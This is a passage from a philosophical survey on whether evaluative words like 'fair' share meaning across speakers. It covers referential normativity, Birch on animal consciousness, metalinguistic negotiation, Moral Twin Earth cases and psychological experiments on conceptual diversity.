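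Eklund argues that the ardent realist's only reasonable way out is to deny that such a community is possible. This requires a thesis he calls referential normativity. According to Schroeter and Schroeter's *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (2021), the thesis is that if two predicates or concepts conventionally have the same normative role, that role makes them refer to the same thing. Wedgwood's theory implies this for B. Eklund claims only that ardent realists need the thesis, not that it is true.

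A realist might instead allow alternative words and hope that they mostly agree. In the formula for dividing coins, for example, every value of *k* gives the partners 50 coins each when they did equal work, and no value from zero up gives the larger share to the partner who did less. Perhaps only the verdicts on which all the alternatives agree matter. Eklund replies that anyone who says this has in effect accepted that the role determines the reference, though the role leaves some cases open. Ana and Ben would then share a concept with a common reference, and in three of their four cases neither would be determinately right.

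### Whether the role is enough

McPherson objects that referential normativity does not help establish ardent realism. He imagines a connective that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" after it. Its role determines what it contributes to the truth of a sentence, but nobody would conclude that reality favours using it. He also cites T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that claims about reasons can be true without any metaphysical commitments. Scanlon answered a version of the problem by denying that the alternative community is possible, and this gave him no reason to become an ardent realist.

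These examples show that the thesis isn't sufficient for ardent realism, but Eklund claimed only that it is necessary. McPherson argues that it isn't necessary either. The rules of chess can require a move that etiquette forbids, because neither has any special authority over what a person should do. He thinks the concept of an *authoritatively* normative property doesn't allow two such properties to conflict in this way. On his view, to insist that there is an equally authoritative starred property is to deny that any property is authoritative, which is ordinary nihilism. He thinks Eklund was too quick to answer an appeal to normative properties by saying that the other community could appeal to normative\* ones.

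McPherson may be right about ardent realism, but his answer would not settle whether Ana and Ben use "fair" to refer to the same property. Even if a single property of divisions has authority over how people should share things, something still has to make their word refer to it. Referential normativity would at least do that, even if it implied nothing about what reality favours.

Whether a normative role can fix what a word refers to depends on what the role includes. McPherson, in a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, complains that the book relies heavily on the idea of a normative role but describes it only abstractly. David Plunkett, one of four critics Eklund answers in *Reply to Critics*, asks which of the many roles associated with a concept count as part of its normative role. Suppose that people in one village refuse any division they call unfair, while people in another accept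 it and blame whoever proposed it. The two villages' words have different roles if a normative role consists in guiding one's own choices, but they may have the same role if it consists in criticising other people. We therefore can't apply referential normativity to the villages' words until we specify which uses count.

Eklund (2012) argued that his problem survives even if sameness of role makes no sense. As long as two communities' words direct people to different actions, anyone who knows about both can wonder which to follow. This defends the problem well, but it doesn't help referential normativity, which can't be stated without the idea of two words having the same role.

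Eklund raised a related difficulty, the "embarrassment of riches". Even if each role determines a single reference, another community's word might compete with ours while having a slightly different role and therefore a different reference. He suggests in reply that perhaps only one of the competing roles has a normative property to go with it. Drake (2020), in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"*, observes that the ardent realist also needs that role to be the role of *our* word. He adds that people who don't share Eklund's intuition have little reason to believe that there is only one such role. In his 2026 paper, Eklund still counts the difficulty as a reason to think that the problem would remain even if role did fix reference.

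### Too little to select a property

In *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?* (2003), Schroeter and Schroeter argued that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". Their later paper turns this into a general objection to referential normativity. A practical role consists of connections with motives, feelings and actions. The thesis is supposed to get from these connections to one specific property, which either applies or fails to apply to each action in every possible situation. They ask what general principle of interpretation could justify that step.

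If an interpreter knows only that people object to whatever they call "unfair", the word could still express an attitude without referring to anything, refer to different properties on different occasions, or refer to a property that nothing has. For referential normativity to be true, the word's practical role has to rule out all of these possibilities and then select one of the remaining properties. The role doesn't exclude even a negative value of *k*. If *k* is −1 and contributions were 60/40, the partner who did less gets 60 coins, and people could object to every other split as strongly as Ana and Ben do.

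The Schroeters hold that an interpretation must help to explain how people reason and must set a standard for whether their beliefs are true. In their example, an interpreter who took the former British prime minister Theresa May's word "Brexit" to refer to the number three couldn't use that interpretation to explain anything she did. For the same reason, an interpretation of "fair" has to take some account of which divisions people call fair and how they argue about them, so the word's practical role doesn't fix what it refers to on its own.

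Eklund has suggested that evaluative words might refer differently from descriptive ones. The Schroeters answer that this wouldn't explain why evaluative words should have a stable reference at all. Wedgwood has a better reply, because he doesn't rely on the role alone. The rule for "and" selects a meaning only together with the requirement that inferences preserve truth, and the rule for B selects a relation only together with facts about correct preferences. If those facts exist, they can rule out the negative value of *k*. To meet the objection, Wedgwood then has to show that practical reasoning has a goal that makes some preferences correct and others mistaken.

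The practical role might also settle more about what a word refers to if more is included in it. McPherson points out that a normative concept also has an "upstream" role, which concerns how people arrive at their judgements. They deliberate, look for evidence and care about getting the answer right. He doubts that people would be making normative judgements at all if they thought it was nonsense to deliberate about what one ought to do, as we would think it nonsense to deliberate about whether a sensation hurts.

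This addition creates a problem in the case of Ana and Ben. If one partner worked longer, Ben takes that as evidence that equal shares would be unfair, but Ana doesn't. If the upstream role includes what counts as evidence, they have different roles, and the practical-role view becomes just a matching account. If it includes only their willingness to consider evidence, they have the same role, but it is again too thin to determine whether the word refers to equal or proportional division. A realist can keep the role thin enough for them to share, and hold that the facts about correctness determine the reference, only by accepting something like Wedgwood's goal.

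### Reference and the question of what to do

Even if a word's practical role fixed what it refers to, that might not settle what to do. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the view that evaluative words often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Replying to Sharon Street, Williamson argues that two communities could both express such truths with different words and still disagree about whose distinction is more natural. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants all this but thinks that even someone who knew everything about meaning couldn't tell us what to do by telling us what our words refer to. If Ben learned that "fair" refers to equal division, he would have to admit that the 50–50 split was fair, but he could still wonder whether to refuse it.

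Clarke-Doane thinks the only people who avoid this problem are non-cognitivists who treat "What ought I to do?" as the question of what to do. A person settles that question by forming an intention, and someone who intends to refuse the coins can't accept them at the same time.

Eklund's 2026 paper concludes that expressivism provides no way out that other views lack. He and Clarke-Doane appear to disagree, but they are asking different questions. Clarke-Doane asks what ends deliberation, and an intention does that. Eklund asks whether anything favours one community's decisions over another's. An expressivist who thinks something does must use one of the strategies realists already had, which are to make sense of the idea that some concepts are privileged or to show that words with the same role must have the same reference. Eklund adds that he may himself believe there is no further question.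 If there isn't, Ana and Ben can each decide what to do about the coins, and nothing beyond their reasons for and against the split makes one decision the right one.

### The case of "conscious"

Whether an animal is conscious matters in practice, much as whether a division is fair does. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, proposes that interests that register in conscious experience, for instance as pain or pleasure, deserve higher moral priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. He calls a state conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. He discusses a study in which octopuses injected with acid groomed the injured spot and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. This behaviour suggests that the octopuses represent the injury as bad, but Birch thinks it leaves open whether they *feel*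 anything.

He examines what follows if consciousness is a physical property that nobody could identify just by reflecting on the concept, a view called type-B materialism. People apply the concept to their own experiences, and he supposes that in humans two properties are present in all and only those experiences. One is a functional property, F, such as making information available throughout the mind. The other, N, is the neural mechanism that produces F in human brains. N is probably confined to mammals, because it seems to involve the neocortex, but birds, fish, octopuses and perhaps robots might have F without N.

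Birch, following David Papineau, argues that nothing about the concept determines which of the two it refers to. Deferring to experts won't help the way it did with "arthritis", because textbooks on consciousness point readers back to their own experience. Our beliefs about consciousness won't help much either, since a type-B materialist thinks many of them are false.

Peter Carruthers compares the concept to the phrase "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose a woman uses the phrase only for places with little poverty and few guns, and in her country these two features always occur together. We could find out which feature she means by showing her some neighbourhoods abroad that have only one of them. But nobody can show a person a bird's mental state from the inside and ask whether it is *that sort* of state.

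Nicholas Shea suggests looking at successful predictions. If the woman correctly predicts that litter in such places will soon disappear, and low poverty explains why, then low poverty is the better candidate. Birch doubts that this works for F and N. People can predict that they will remember what they consciously perceive, but F and N explain this success equally well, F at the level of the mind and N at the level of the brain.

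If he is right, it is indeterminate whether the interests of many animals deserve the higher priority. Birch considers four policies for acting despite this indeterminacy. The table shows how they apply to a bird that has F but not N.

| Policy | If the bird's interests conflict with a mammal's | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the bird as conscious or as not conscious, but be consistent | The outcome depends on the initial choice | A great deal hangs on an arbitrary choice |
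| Treat the bird as conscious wherever it might suffer | The mammal gets no preference for being a clear case | Definite obligations seem to matter more than indefinite ones |
| Do the same, but always put clear cases first | The mammal comes first | It favours animals with brains like ours |
| Do the same, but give clear cases extra weight | The mammal's interests count for more | It has the same bias, and the size of the weight is arbitrary |

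To show the bias, Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves the ability to reflect on its experiences and on ethics. The birds' concept of consciousness is indeterminate between F and the mechanism that produces F in *bird* brains. By the same reasoning, these birds could give humans a lower priority.

One argument is that the word's ethical role determines what it refers to. On an account modelled on Wedgwood's, "conscious" would refer to the property that makes it correct to give a being's interests the higher priority. The birds' word has the same ethical role, so if referential normativity applies to it, both words refer to the same property. If each word is also true of its own users' experiences, that property can't be N, which birds lack, or the birds' own mechanism, which humans lack, so F is the only remaining candidate.

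The argument depends on treating "conscious" as if it worked like "ought". A fisherman who doesn't care what octopuses feel can still wonder whether they feel anything, and he seems to be asking the same question as a scientist who studies animal welfare. A creature could also be conscious without meriting the priority. Birch discusses an imagined animal whose only experience is of a slight brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and he finds it plausible that this would not raise the animal's moral standing. Consciousness therefore seems to be different from the property that merits the priority, even if that property requires consciousness.

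People also cite consciousness as a *reason* for giving an animal's interests more weight. If "conscious" referred to whatever made the extra weight correct, it would be much less informative to say that an octopus's interests deserve more weight because it is conscious. And if we had good grounds for thinking that F matters morally and N does not, we could give birds and octopuses with F the higher priority for that reason, even if "conscious" remained indeterminate between F and N.

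## Whether real disagreement requires a shared concept

Hare argued that because the missionary and the cannibals disagree about who is good, they must mean the same thing by "good". People who say that Ana and Ben share a concept of fairness often reason the same way. The argument assumes that two people can disagree about whether a split is fair only if one of them denies exactly what the other asserts. If that is false, Ana and Ben might seriously disagree even if they have different concepts of fairness and what each says is true.

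### Stevenson on disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson rejected this assumption in the 1930s. In one of his examples, two people planning an evening out want different things: one wants to go to the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony. They may agree about the film, the music and the price of the tickets. Stevenson held that they still disagree, because they want incompatible things and each is trying to change what the other wants. He later called this "disagreement in attitude", as opposed to "disagreement in belief".

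Suppose Ben did 60 percent of the work, and Ana favours a 50–50 split while he opposes it. They disagree in attitude even if they have different concepts and neither says anything false about the split.

People can want incompatible things without disagreeing. Two shoppers who reach for the last loaf both want it, but they may agree about who has the better claim to it. Ana and Ben's attitudes, however, conflict over how people should divide things, regardless of who gains.

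Stevenson also noticed that people can try to change one another's attitudes by redefining a word. Calling someone "cultured" praises them and also describes them, for instance as well read. Someone who cares more about imagination can say that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, and so direct the praise at different people. He thought that in many seemingly ordinary disputes, people are trying to change what a word of praise or blame describes.

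### Arguing for a way of using a word

Plunkett and Sundell defend a more general view that doesn't depend on Stevenson's emotivism. They distinguish disputes, which are conversations, from disagreements, which can exist between people who never meet. On their view, two people disagree only if they accept things (such as beliefs, plans or preferences) that make incompatible demands on whoever accepts them. This condition doesn't require either person to express the conflict, let alone in the literal meaning of a sentence.

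In one of their examples, someone says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and someone else replies that there are two. On a familiar theory of number words, the first sentence literally means that there is at least one proton, and the second that there are at least two. Both are then true, since the nucleus contains exactly two. But the first speaker believes and conveys that there is exactly one, so the speakers really disagree, and the first is wrong.

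These speakers mean the same things by their words. To find a disagreement between people who don't, Plunkett and Sundell begin with an example from the linguist Chris Barker. A visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country. The host points out Feynman, whose height they can both see, and says that Feynman is tall. The visitor learns something about the local standard for "tall", but nothing about Feynman's height.

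Speakers can also use a word in this way to recommend a standard. Two cooks who have tasted the same chili may agree about how hot it is but still argue about whether it is "spicy", because the answer affects whether they add more spice. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

Plunkett and Sundell's closest parallel to Ana and Ben comes from a debate that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century should include the racehorse Secretariat. Both sides knew how fast and strong the horse was and which races he had won. Suppose one side consistently applied "athlete" to some animals as well as to humans, while the other applied it only to humans. Plunkett and Sundell take this difference as evidence, though not proof, that the two sides expressed different concepts with the word.

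If one side used "athlete" in a wide sense and the other used it in a narrow sense, then the first truly said that Secretariat was an athlete and the second truly said that he wasn't. But by using the word as they did, they also recommended conflicting ways of using it. The choice mattered to them because people admire and reward athletes, so how the word is used affects who gets admired and rewarded.

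On the same analysis, Ana truly says that the 50–50 split is equal, and Ben truly says that it isn't proportional. She also wants people to call equal splits "fair", while he wants them to call proportional splits "fair". Both care because the word has a practical role: people let splits they call "fair" stand and reopen those they call "unfair". Plunkett and Sundell stress that such a role need not be part of a word's meaning, since it may just be a social fact about what people do once someone has applied the word. On the practical-role view, the role of "fair" makes Ana's concept and Ben's the same. On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, the role belongs to the word, and Ana and Ben disagree about which of two concepts the word should express.

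If this is right, philosophers don't have to find a meaning of "fair" that is general enough for Ana and Ben to share but specific enough to distinguish fairness from other values. Plunkett and Sundell claim that a disagreement doesn't by itself show that the people involved mean the same thing, but not that every evaluative dispute involves different meanings.

An externalist could reply that a common history or community gives "fair" one meaning for both Ana and Ben. Plunkett and Sundell answer that externalists need metalinguistic negotiation too. For example, a British and an American employee of a catering company might know that their dialects differ and still argue about whether the menu should say that burgers come with "chips". No plausible externalist would say that "chips" has the same meaning in both dialects. Plunkett and Sundell suspect that it would be arbitrary to draw a line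 between this case and the "athlete" case without first examining the cases in detail.

At least one difference between the two cases isn't arbitrary. The American can grant that "burgers come with chips" is true as his colleague uses the words, and still object to printing it. Ana would not ordinarily grant that the split is unfair as Ben uses the word, but would say he is wrong about whether it is unfair.

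### Whether Ana and Ben are arguing about a word

Plunkett and Sundell give little weight to the fact that most people in Ana's position would deny that they were arguing about a word. Speakers can tell that they disagree and that the disagreement matters, but they can't reliably tell whether the conflict lies in what their sentences literally mean or in what they convey by other means. Even theorists disagree about how to separate the two.

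People may also have good reasons not to restate their views in other words. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or get information. The US Justice Department once reserved the word for pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or the permanent loss of an important bodily function. Two people who followed these definitions could debate waterboarding without using the word "torture", but the one who opposed it would lose the condemnation the word carries.

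An argument about a word also doesn't have to be a matter of taste. In a biology class, a definition of "fruit" that includes tomatoes is better than a chef's definition, because it groups things that are alike in nature. If one definition of "fair" is better than another for a similar reason, Ana or Ben could be mistaken about how to use the word.

These replies explain why Ana might not recognise what her own argument is about, but they don't explain as easily why a decision about the word would not satisfy her. Suppose the town votes to use "fair" only for proportional splits. People arguing about whether Missouri is in the Midwest could accept a similar vote on "Midwest" and move on, but Ana would keep objecting in other words.

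Plunkett and Sundell can say that Ana and Ben argue about the word because they disagree about the coins, just as a couple might argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car. But if Ana and Ben would still disagree about the coins after their argument about the word ended, perhaps the disagreement was about the coins all along.

### Chalmers's test

In 2011 David Chalmers proposed a test for verbal disputes. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. Their dispute was merely verbal unless they can find a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, and that was part of what they were arguing about.

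The table shows the test applied to Ana and Ben, with more words banned at each step. At every step, they agree that Ben did 60 percent of the work and that the 50–50 split is equal but not proportional.

| Banned words | What remains of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| "fair", "unfair" | Whether Ana owes Ben ten coins |
| also "owe", "deserve", "due" | Whether Ana ought to hand over ten coins |
| also "ought", "should", "reason" | No claim that they can state, but Ben still asks for the coins and Ana still refuses |

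The first two rows show that the quarrel isn't merely verbal, but not that Ana and Ben have two concepts of fairness, because people who shared one concept would also have these things left to argue about.

The second row also makes it harder to do without shared concepts altogether. If "ought" expresses one concept for both of them, they contradict each other about what Ana ought to do. On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, people argue about how they *should* use a word. They recognise that if the word is "should" itself, the analysis has to use the disputed word. They allow that disagreements involving the most basic evaluative words may therefore require a shared meaning, though they point out that philosophers haven't settled which words are basic. Chalmers, too, thought that his test stops working for concepts that people can't express in other terms.

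In the third row, Ana and Ben may have no evaluative concept in common. Whether they still disagree depends on whether conflicting attitudes or plans are enough for disagreement, as Stevenson and Gibbard thought. So the claim that they can disagree without sharing a concept of *fairness* is easier to defend than the claim that they can disagree without sharing any evaluative concept.

### Disagreement about reasons

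Some naturalists have used similar ideas to answer the objection from Moral Twin Earth, where different natural properties regulate people's moral words. Elliott and Isserow cite Heimir Geirsson (2005) among those who locate the disagreement in people's attitudes rather than in what their sentences mean. Their own reply is that the conflict is between ordinary beliefs about reasons, not beliefs about words.

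They start with misunderstandings between Sonya, who comes from Earth, and Kano, who comes from another world. Kano seems to say that it is fine to torture puppies for fun. Sonya is horrified until she learns that his word "torture" means "play with", so this dispute was merely verbal. In another case, he seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and his word "conscious" turns out to mean "able to speak". This does not reassure her, because if he thinks it is fine to torture anything that can speak, he must think it is fine to torture conscious beings that can speak. Sonya thinks it is not, so they really disagreed even though they also misunderstood each other.

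Suppose Sonya calls giving to charity "obligatory" and Kano says it is not. The word refers to different properties in their communities, and both speakers are telling the truth. But each community treats what it calls "obligatory" as a source of especially weighty reasons. So Sonya believes people usually have weighty reasons other than self-interest to give to charity, and Kano believes they don't. Elliott and Isserow argue that people can have these beliefs without a moral concept. Even people with no idea of morality could weigh practical reasons against reasons for belief.

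In the same way, Ana and Ben can disagree about whether Ana has a strong reason to hand over ten coins, whatever each means by "fair". Treating the disagreement as one about reasons for acting also better explains how people who have never met can disagree. Plunkett and Sundell would say that Ben and an islander disagree because each has a view about which concept should guide how people share things. But an islander who has never heard of proportional division may have no view about which concept to use, even though he has views about how to divide the fish.

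This reply still relies on a shared concept of a reason. Elliott and Isserow consider a variant in which the two communities' words for reasons, and for what a person ought to do all things considered, also refer to different things. They answer that the communities would probably still disagree. The communities' normative theories connect with the rest of the world in similar ways but apply the words differently, so the theories are likely to have inconsistent implications about the non-normative world.

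That answer is less convincing for Ana and Ben. Her theory might imply that careful thinkers object to unequal splits, and his might imply that they object to disproportionate ones. Those claims may conflict, but if an observer showed Ana and Ben that careful thinkers differ, the two would still disagree about the ten coins.

### Dowell on imagined languages

Plunkett and Sundell accept the intuition that the people on the two planets disagree, and explain it without a shared meaning. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, raises a different objection by arguing that such intuitions are not evidence about the meaning of English words.

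A theory of what English words mean should help explain how English speakers communicate, coordinate and gather information. Children learn to do this early and from little evidence. They learn around 60,000 words by the end of high school, about ten a day, many of them after a single encounter. Blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones, although a blind child who recognises water by taste and feel identifies it differently from a sighted child who lives by the sea.

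To judge whether a word in an imagined language means the same as "right", a speaker would have to know which similarities in use make two words from different languages mean the same thing. Dowell thinks it implausible that a child must know this to use "right" competently, and nobody would demand it for "elm". She compares a speaker's judgement about whether the two words share a meaning to a layman's opinion about whether two biological processes are of the same type.

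In Putnam's thought experiment about water, speakers apply their own word when they decide whether XYZ is water. The usual question about Moral Twin Earth is instead whether two people who speak different languages mean the same thing or can disagree.

If Dowell is right, Boyd has nothing to explain away, and the practical-role view loses its best-known support. But her argument applies less clearly to Ana and Ben, who belong to the same community. When Ben says that the split is unfair and Ana answers that it isn't, they are using their own words in the ordinary way, and Dowell accepts ordinary use as evidence.

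Translation may also provide evidence she would have to accept. If visitors who translate "tavo" as "fair" can then trade and settle disputes with the islanders, the translation has helped people communicate and coordinate.

### Sinhababu's astronaut

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* raises the problem for Boyd's theory without a second speaker. In his example, an astronaut wakes in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse asks her whether it is right to push a bystander off a bridge if his body will stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The astronaut says it is wrong.

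The nurse describes two nearly identical planets. On the first, total happiness causally regulates moral words, and after thousands of years of debate people agree that one should push the bystander. On the second, treating people as ends in themselves regulates these words, and people agree that one should not. Investigators then discover that the astronaut comes from the first planet, so the crash has probably distorted her moral judgement.

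On Boyd's theory as Sinhababu presents it, the astronaut should now conclude that it is right to push the bystander. Sinhababu thinks that facts about what regulates her words don't settle whether pushing is right. But he thinks she should accept that water is XYZ if she had learned instead that XYZ regulated "water" on her home planet and that the crash had damaged her scientific memory.

The astronaut isn't disagreeing or negotiating with anyone, and she is applying her own word, as Dowell requires. But she has some reason to defer to the long debate on her planet, and this reason could affect people's intuitions about the case. Sinhababu therefore offers a version in which the property that regulates "right" on her home planet makes the word apply to killing strangers. Learning that she came from there would hardly persuade her that killing strangers is right.

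Dowell could reply that judgements like the astronaut's aren't evidence either. She is sympathetic to Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word's meaning depends on the function that has kept it in use, and speakers need not know what fixes its reference. Sinhababu answers that this theory agrees with people's intuition that XYZ isn't water. If intuition is right about that case, he sees no reason to think it wrong about the astronaut. But a correct intuition about "water" is fairly weak support for an intuition about a moral word.

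In a second case, Sinhababu imagines that sexism, racism and class hierarchy turn out to be the strongest influences on moral words over all of history. On a causal theory, these would be morally right. He raises the same objection to the Schroeters' connectedness account, because it lets the attitudes and practices of a whole tradition help determine what moral words refer to. The Schroeters can give an answer that Boyd can't, because they look for the interests that *justify* a practice as well as those that sustain it.

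The two cases show that even a good account of disagreement would not be enough to save a theory like Boyd's, because the theory might still misidentify what is right. Neither case shows that disagreement requires a shared concept.

### Arguments that combine different people's claims

People also use one another's claims as premises, which is harder to explain if they have different concepts. Suppose Ben says partners should divide the coins again whenever a division is unfair, and Ana agrees. Later he proposes taking 60 coins and giving her 40. She says this is unfair and that, by his own principle, they should divide the coins again.

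If Ana and Ben have two concepts, her argument is invalid because it uses "unfair" in two senses. Ben's principle is that partners should divide again whenever a division isn't proportional, and Ana's premise is that a 60–40 division isn't equal. Together, these don't imply that the partners should divide again. But Ben would be unlikely to complain that she had changed the meaning of the word. He would say that a 60–40 division isn't unfair, and so reject her premise while accepting that her conclusion follows from it.

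Someone who thinks Ana and Ben have two different concepts can still make the argument valid by appealing to what they convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Ben conveys that partners should redo whatever people ought to call "unfair". Ana conveys that people ought to call the 60–40 division "unfair". Together, these claims imply that the partners should redo the division.

However, the reasoning now depends only on a thought that Ana and Ben have in common, about what people ought to call "unfair", and not on their separate concepts of equality and proportion. One of them affirms this thought about a division and the other denies it, and it makes their arguments valid. It therefore plays most of the role that a shared concept of unfairness was supposed to play.

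### Evidence that would decide

Both sides can explain why Ana and Ben argue and why it matters to them, so more examples of serious disagreements will not settle the question. Surveys of what people say about moral disagreement are relevant, but Dowell's argument and Plunkett and Sundell's both give reasons to be cautious about ordinary speakers' theories of meaning. How people go on using the word may be better evidence.

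One test of whether two people share a concept is what they say about their old verdicts after changing their minds. A British cook who adopts the American use of "chips" won't think her old menus were false. Suppose Ben persuades Ana that work matters, and an observer then explains to her which rule she used to follow. If she says her old verdicts were true in the sense she gave the word then, that supports the view that she had a different concept. If she says they were false, that supports the view that she and Ben shared one.

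A case in which nothing practical is at stake would also help. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to obey an arbitrator, who awards Ben 60 coins. Ana hands over the extra ten, and both think she ought to. Neither bears a grudge, cares how other people use "fair", or has a view about how anyone should divide anything in future. If they still think they disagree about whether the award was fair, conflicting plans and rival recommendations about how to use the word will not explain why, but a shared concept could. If they decide that the answer depends on what one means by "fair", they probably had two concepts.

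## How far speakers' criteria differ in experiments

Psychologists have tried to find out how much real speakers' criteria differ, and whether speakers notice. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. If each variant were a separate concept, people would misunderstand each other in most conversations about penguins.

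### Counting the variants of a word

In the first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States compared either ten animals or ten American politicians. Each participant received one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the animal that was more similar to a finch and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Participants saw every pair twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random.

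The researchers wrote each person's answers as a row of 36 zeros and ones, and sorted the rows for each word into clusters. They used a statistical model, called a Chinese restaurant process, that prefers to have few clusters but also wants people in the same cluster to answer alike. Before looking at any answers, the model gives a division of *n* people into clusters of sizes *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ this probability:

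(*x*₁ − 1)! × (*x*₂ − 1)! × … × (*x*ₖ − 1)! / *n*!

Before their answers are considered, four people have a 6/24 probability of forming a single cluster and a 1/24 probability of forming four clusters of one person each. The answers can outweigh this difference. The assumed rate of agreement on a question is 88% for two people in the same cluster, which is how often people repeated their own answers, and 50% for two people in different clusters. If only two people had taken part, one cluster would be more probable if they disagreed about ten or fewer of the 36 pairs, and two clusters if they disagreed about more. In a larger sample, the dividing line also depends on everyone else's answers.

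About 90 people judged each word, and a sample of that size can miss rare variants. Marti and colleagues estimated the number missed with a formula that ecologists use to count unobserved species. If many clusters contain only one person, the sample has probably missed other clusters. Suppose 90 people fall into ten clusters, including four with one person each and two with two people each. The basic formula adds (89/90) × 4² / (2 × 2), or about four, for a total of about fourteen clusters. The version the researchers used can add a further correction.

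In a second experiment, on features, sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or politicians, and 1,000 others then answered questions such as whether a finch is smart. The table compares the two experiments.

| Measure | Similarity judgements | Feature judgements |
|---|---|---|
| How often people repeated their own answers | 88% | 86% |
| Clusters per animal in the sample | 5 to 13 | 6 to 11 |
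| Clusters per politician in the sample | 9 to 19 | 6 to 16 |
| Estimated variants per word in the population | 5 to 50 | 6 to 66 |

In the first experiment, the chance that two people belonged to the same cluster was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

Marti and colleagues also report that two people chosen at random agreed about 50% of the time, with averages for single words between 33% and 62%. An average of 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement. If a share *p* of people gives one of two possible answers, two people chosen at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. In groups of 90, the rate could hardly fall below 49%. People therefore probably agreed more often than reported. The clustering doesn't depend on these figures, because it uses the answers themselves.

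Participants were poor at predicting agreement, expecting about two thirds of other people to share their answer almost regardless of how many did. Even those who gave rare answers tended to think they were in the majority. Participants' guesses rose for answers that over 80% of people gave, so they had some idea of which questions were easy.

### Different concepts of penguins or different conceptions

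None of these questions was about which animals are penguins. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still point to the same birds at the zoo. Like the people who thought of dogs as cuddly or frightening, they may have different conceptions of the same concept.

This is especially clear for the politicians. Suppose two people fall into different clusters for Abraham Lincoln, and one says that he was born in Kentucky while the other denies it. They are plainly talking about the same man, and one of them is wrong. If they had different concepts of Lincoln in the sense that matters for contradiction, the second person would not be denying what the first said. The clusters for "Lincoln" therefore can't be concepts in that sense, and since the researchers used the same method for "penguin", there is little reason to treat the penguin clusters differently.

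An externalist can accept all the data and say that everyone in the study shares the concept of a penguin, because the birds and the biologists fix what the word refers to. On the connectedness account, small differences in how people compare animals are far too small to split a tradition. A defender of matching can agree with both if only the criteria for picking out penguins have to match. Only someone who thinks that every association helps make up a concept has to treat the clusters as separate concepts, and they would probably expect nearly as many concepts as people. Marti and colleagues found fewer, and take this as evidence against the view that every use of a concept is entirely idiosyncratic. They also say that a longer test would probably find more variants, so the estimate of ten to thirty depends partly on the length of the test.

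Fodor pointed out that comparing two people's concepts requires other concepts they share, and the feature experiment faces this problem. Most participants agreed that Donald Trump was rich and not humble, but were divided over whether he was interesting. The researchers acknowledge that people may have meant different things by "interesting".

Marti and colleagues suggest that differences like these help explain why people talk past each other in politics, and why they don't notice. But participants only predicted how others would answer a question about similarity. Someone who wrongly expects most people to find penguins more like chickens than whales may still understand what those people mean by "penguin".

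### Habits of comparison

Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, looked at whether the differences arise because some people compare things mainly by category and others by where or how they are found. A seal is like a whale because both are mammals, but it may also be like a penguin because both live in cold places. In their first experiment, they analysed answers from 48 participants, about 35 of whom relied consistently on one or both kinds of similarity. In a second experiment with 80 people, those who compared animals by category also tended to compare artefacts that way (a moderate correlation of 0.33), for example by judging a train more like a motorcycle than like a platform.

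A person's answers about seals partly reflect a habit that also affects their answers about trains, so the clusters for "seal" are less likely to reflect different knowledge of seals. Someone who thinks a train is more like a platform than like a motorcycle still knows what a train is for.

But the habit may have some effect on communication. In a third experiment, one person gave three clues to a word, such as "bird", "beak" and "scavenger" for "vulture", and others tried to guess it. Pairs with more similar habits did slightly better, but mainly when both tended to compare by category. Only the habit measured on artefacts predicted success, and the effect of the difference between partners was barely distinguishable from zero. The players also couldn't ask each other questions, as people ordinarily do to sort out a misunderstanding.

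Another explanation of variation is that some cases are unclear. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tested this with cartoon faces in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. In the first experiment, 253 people adjusted the faces one feature at a time, each passing the result on to the next person. Some chains tried to make the faces happy, some sad, and some hard to classify. Another 684 people then rated how well words like "happy" and "sad" fitted the resulting faces.

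People disagreed most about the ambiguous faces when the question was whether the emotion was positive or negative. But they differed more over how happy the clearly happy faces were than over how happy the ambiguous ones were, so borderline cases don't account for all of the variation. These were ratings on a scale, though. Two people can differ over how happy a beaming face is without either denying that it is happy, whereas Ana and Ben give opposite verdicts.

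*Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* compares native speakers of English with native speakers of Chinese who are proficient in English. Both groups reported how strongly they associated other words with 42 English nouns. Their answers differed to some extent for every noun, and the evidence of a difference was strong for nearly 95% of them. A statistical model assigned more than one concept to about 69% of the nouns, and in about 64% of those cases the division was related to the speakers' native language. The results suggest that upbringing shapes what people associate with a word. But people who associate "breakfast" with different foods, such as rice porridge and toast, can still agree about which meal it is.

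### Experiments that ask people to apply a word

An earlier study is closer to the case of Ana and Ben because it asked people to apply words to cases. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, gave 104 people short descriptions and pairs of opposites. Participants had to say, for example, whether it is fairness or unfairness to pay none of your workers because you can't afford to pay them all, whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice, and whether the destruction of a building full of murderers is good.

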